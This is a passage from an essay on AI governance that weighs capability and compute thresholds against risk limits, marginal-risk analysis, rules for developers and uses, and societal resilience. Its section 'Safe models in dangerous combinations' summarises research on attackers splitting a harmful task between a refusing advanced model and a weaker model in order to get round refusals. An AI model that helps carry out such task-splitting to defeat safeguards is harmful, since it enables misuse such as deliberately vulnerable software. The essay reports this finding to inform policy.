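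These figures suggest that experts take both dangers seriously and worry more about capability. Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures summarise beliefs, not measured frequencies. The comparison is also less clear because the study's definition of dangerous capabilities includes harm from a capable system that fails.

Unreliability is a good reason to reject a single overall capability score, but not to stop measuring capability. A driving test is a capability threshold that works in the opposite direction from OpenAI's, since it keeps people off the road until they drive well enough. An AI system in a hospital or an army could face a similar minimum standard, based on how well it does its job there. It might then need two tests, one to check that it is good enough for its work and another to check whether it is capable enough to help an attacker.

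To be enough at Minab, a minimum standard would have had to cover the people and data as well as the software, and that whole arrangement is harder to test than a model.

### Safe models in dangerous combinations

Developers usually test one model at a time, but an attacker can use several. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested advanced models, which refuse harmful requests, together with weaker ones that mostly don't. The advanced model did difficult work that looked harmless, and the weaker one used the results for a harmful task. On a test of writing software with deliberate security flaws, Claude 3 Opus and a version of Llama 2 succeeded together 43% of the time, while neither succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone.

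This was one of the largest gains. Adding Claude 3 Opus to another weak model, Mistral 7B, only doubled its success rate, from 24% to 50%. Jones and colleagues used one AI model to write the tasks and another to judge the results, because paying experts to check 12,000 answers would have cost too much.

The experiment seems to count more against safeguards than against thresholds. When used alone, the advanced models failed because they refused, and most of the weak ones failed because they lacked ability. Combining them gave the attacker something like an advanced model that never refuses. Refusals are therefore a weak protection, because the advanced model can contribute to harm without answering a request that looks harmful. OpenAI already tests versions of its models that rarely refuse, so its tests may detect the ability that such a combination would exploit.

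Success also tended to rise when either model in the pair was more capable. That supports measuring capability, although it means a model below every threshold can still make a stronger one more dangerous.

Tests of single models are less informative when models with different skills work together, or when large numbers of agents do, as in the Hugging Face attack. Yet Slattery and colleagues found that only 7% of existing lists of AI risks covered dangers from several AI systems interacting. A developer could test groups of its own agents before release, but it could hardly test its model with every other model, including those that don't exist yet.

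### Small models that escape compute thresholds

The legal thresholds based on training computation face a separate objection. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, questions whether a model's risks change once its training passes some amount of computation. She doubts that computation is a good guide to risk and warns that thresholds based on it may soon be obsolete.

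There are several ways for a model below a compute threshold to match one above it:

- Developers find more efficient training methods.
- They train a small model to imitate a large one, which takes much less computation than starting afresh.
- They adapt an existing model, typically with less than 1% of the computation that its original training took, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).
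- They let the model do more computation each time it answers a question.

Using more computation to run a model can improve its results without changing the model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests that someone could use 100,000 times the usual computation on a few important tasks and get results like those of a much more advanced model. A regulator could add a lower threshold for models trained to benefit from extra computation, but the paper still predicts that running models this way will be a big challenge for compute thresholds.

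Efficiency gains can quickly reduce the computation needed for a given ability. If that amount fell to a third each year, a model that needed 10^26 operations today would need 10^25 in about two years. This rate is invented, but costs have fallen fast in the past. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, report that training GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that, partly because hardware had improved.

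Meanwhile, more and more models will pass the same threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, 165 models will have passed the European threshold of 10^25 operations, and 81 will have passed 10^26, the level that California and New York use. A fixed threshold can therefore become both too strict, because ordinary models pass it, and too lax, because efficient dangerous ones stay below it.

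*The Limits of Thresholds*, a paper from Cohere, the AI company where Hooker worked, suggests thresholds that change over time and other ways of choosing which models to examine. A threshold that rises with the best models would keep the number of models to examine manageable. But an ability that was dangerous in 2026 will still be dangerous in 2029, even if other models have become more capable, unless people have built defences by then.

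Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler reply to Hooker in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that she raises relevant problems but think she misjudges the thresholds' purpose. In their view, a compute threshold should be used to select models for closer examination, not to determine which ones are dangerous. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, adds that new dangers will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute. If so, a compute threshold gives regulators an early warning even if smaller models catch up later.

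That defence works better for general-purpose models than for specialised ones. A small program built only for biological research might have a dangerous skill that larger models lack. It would fall below a compute threshold but could still cross a capability threshold if someone tested it. But its developer might be a university laboratory with no safety policy and no legal duty to run the test.

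### The case for testing ability

Greater ability may still make large-scale harm more likely, even if all four criticisms are right. Grey and Segerie (2025) claim in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that "more capable AI systems create larger-scale risks", but their graph of risk rising with capability is only an illustration. Indirect evidence from people, such as the greater toll of attacks by better-educated suicide bombers, also supports this possibility.

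The laboratory evidence is weaker because the 2025 trial was too small to show whether AI gave novices a moderate benefit. If later trials found that much better models gave novices little help, companies would have less reason to set their biological thresholds at the point where a model helps novices.

Thresholds also have a practical advantage because developers can test ability before anyone outside the company has the model, whereas nobody can observe misuse in advance. This matters most when a developer releases a model's weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that the developer can't recall downloaded copies and normally can't see how people use them, so a test before release is the last chance to keep a dangerous ability from spreading.

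Waiting for evidence of harm would be especially risky with rare disasters. If each of 100 dangerous models had a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe during a year, independently of the others, the chance of a year without one would be

0.97^100 ≈ 0.05

A year without a disaster would therefore rule out risks much above 3% per model with reasonable confidence. It would not rule out a risk of 1% per model, because at that level there would be a 37% chance of no disaster that year. A 1% chance of thousands of deaths might still justify strong safeguards. The lack of AI disasters so far is weak evidence that thresholds are unnecessary. Minab is also weak evidence that they are badly designed.

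### Setting limits on risk itself

A regulator could limit expected harm and leave capability out of the rule. Other industries do this. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Koessler and colleagues imagine a similar rule for AI, under which a model must not raise the probability of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

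Such a *risk threshold* would apply to weak and strong systems alike. A limit of 500 serious errors a year would allow System A and stop System B, but it would also stop System A if someone gave it the million decisions. Regulators could also measure different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths, which would make it easier to see whether they were being much stricter about hacking than about biological weapons.

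Nobody can yet estimate most of these risks reliably. Aircraft engineers can test parts thousands of times and study many years of flights, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count. A company would also have an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest choosing an acceptable level of risk, estimating the capability level at which a model would exceed it, and setting the capability threshold there. This would at least force companies to explain why they set a threshold where they did, though the explanation could be no more reliable than the estimates.

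### Comparing harm with what would happen anyway

A limit on total harm can forbid an improvement. Suppose that people now make the million decisions in the example and get 1% of them wrong. System B would then prevent

1,000,000 × (0.01 − 0.001) = 9,000

serious errors a year, even though it makes 1,000 of its own. *Marginal risk* is the difference that a system makes compared with the tools and practices people would otherwise use. For B it is negative if B replaces these people, but positive if B makes new decisions that nobody needed to make before.

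Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open models. Researchers should describe the threat, the existing risk, the existing defences, the evidence that the model adds to the risk, how easily people could defend against the added risk, and the assumptions behind the assessment. Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. Those six studies couldn't establish by themselves that open models had made society less safe, though their gaps didn't prove them wrong.

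The results varied with the type of harm. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little to the danger from automatic searches for software flaws, partly because defenders could use them too. That judgement may no longer hold for the much better models of 2026. Kapoor and colleagues also found a considerable added risk from fake sexual images of real people, which anyone could make with programs small enough to run on a phone. These images clearly cause serious harm, though not large-scale harm in the sense of mass death, and no threshold for catastrophic abilities would flag the systems that make them.

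Capability thresholds already use marginal risk to some extent, since they rely partly on uplift trials. Marginal risk analysis is less useful for dangers nobody has thought of, because its first step is to name the threat. It also doesn't determine how much added risk is acceptable in return for a model's benefits.

### Regulating developers or uses

Another option is to regulate the company instead of the model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this for the largest developers in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. They suggested that spending on AI research could be one test for which companies to regulate. California already takes this approach partly, by placing extra duties on high-revenue developers.

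Rules for a whole company can cover how it trains and tests models, how it secures its computers and how its models work together, so they would suit the Hugging Face attack better than a rule that starts when a company releases a model. A developer also couldn't avoid them by making one model slightly smaller. But they wouldn't cover a small company with a dangerous specialised model, or an army or hospital that used a large company's model badly.

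Controls on use and access deal with those institutions. Examples include the EU's rules for high-risk uses and a requirement that a second person approve an irreversible action. Such controls would probably have done more than any capability test to prevent the school strike or the false report about the ship, if they had applied to armed forces and people had followed them.

Rules about use are less effective against criminals, who don't register what they are doing. A forbidden use is also hard to recognise from the outside. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of someone asking a model to find flaws in a program, which could be the first step of an attack or an ordinary part of making the program safer. Rules about use therefore work best where an identifiable institution is responsible, while limits on who can get a dangerous ability matter more where the user wants to hide.

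### Building resilience

All these rules are meant to control AI or the people who develop and use it. Bernardi and colleagues argue that society should also adapt, by reducing the harm that a given ability causes once people have it. They divide such measures into avoiding harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage. For example, a company can protect itself against fraudulent emails written with AI by making its employees' contact details harder to find, training employees to recognise the emails, and limiting what a thief could do with stolen files.

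They argue, in part, that controls on capability will become harder to enforce. As training gets cheaper, a fixed capability threshold will eventually apply to many small developers and perhaps to private individuals, whom governments could hardly supervise without intruding on ordinary life. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also favour resilience in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They worry that keeping powerful AI in a few hands would leave society dependent on a few defences that could fail.

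Resilience has the advantage that nobody has to know in advance which system or person will be dangerous. When South Korean railways replaced flammable train interiors after the Daegu fire, they didn't need to know who the next arsonist would be, how capable he was or what his motive was. Backups, security patches and independent checks on military targets would likewise help against both highly capable attackers and simple mistakes.

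But it took a disaster to get those interiors replaced. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring how well societies could cope with shocks from advanced AI, which might reveal weaknesses earlier. Still, replacing equipment or building up medical supplies can take years, while a new model can reach millions of people in days. Societies might have no adequate defence ready for some threats, such as a new disease that spreads before doctors have a treatment. A capability threshold could give defenders time to prepare by delaying the release of a dangerous ability, as OpenAI tried to do with Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. The delay helps only if defenders spend it strengthening their defences.
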